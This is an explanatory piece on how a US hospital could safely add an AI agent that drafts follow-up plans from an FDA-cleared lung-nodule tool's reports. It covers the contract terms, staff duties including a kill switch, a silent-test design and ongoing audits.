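Suppose a US hospital uses an FDA-cleared tool that reports lung nodules on CT scans. The hospital wants to add an agent that reads the tool's written report and the patient's record, then drafts a follow-up plan for the radiologist. The hospital should first ask the tool's maker to test and support the agent as part of its product. If the maker declines, the hospital can still add a limited version, as long as the agent reads no images, places no orders itself and meets the conditions of the FDA's policy on decision support.

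The hospital would set conditions on the connection between the tool and the agent, and assign duties to its own staff. Ordinary code, not the agent, would copy the nodule's size and every warning from the tool's report onto the radiologist's screen. The contract would fix the model version, require 30 days' notice of any change and forbid the agent's maker from disclaiming liability for injuries.

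| Task | Who is responsible | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A senior chest radiologist who had no part in the purchase | Runs the agent silently on current cases, then tests how colleagues respond to correct and wrong drafts |
| Approve changes | The chief medical information officer | Blocks any new version of the agent or the imaging tool until the radiologist has repeated the tests |
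| Receive reports | The patient safety officer | Traces each error, informs both makers and sends FDA any report that the law requires |
| Switch it off | The radiologist on duty | Disables the agent at once, without asking the committee that bought it |

The silent test should include at least 300 reports that contain a warning. If the agent omits none of the warnings, the true omission rate is probably below 1 per cent. A test with 300 ordinary reports and only ten warnings would be much weaker evidence. The radiologist should also give the agent some deliberately false findings, since an agent that ignores the imaging tool can look accurate until the tool finds something unexpected.

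Once the agent is in use, the safety officer would compare a monthly sample of its drafts with the full records, because busy radiologists won't report every omission. The hospital should decide in advance which events will stop the project, such as one delayed cancer diagnosis or two missing warnings in a month. The imaging tool's own report must still go directly to the radiologist, so that the radiologist gets the result even if the agent is switched off.
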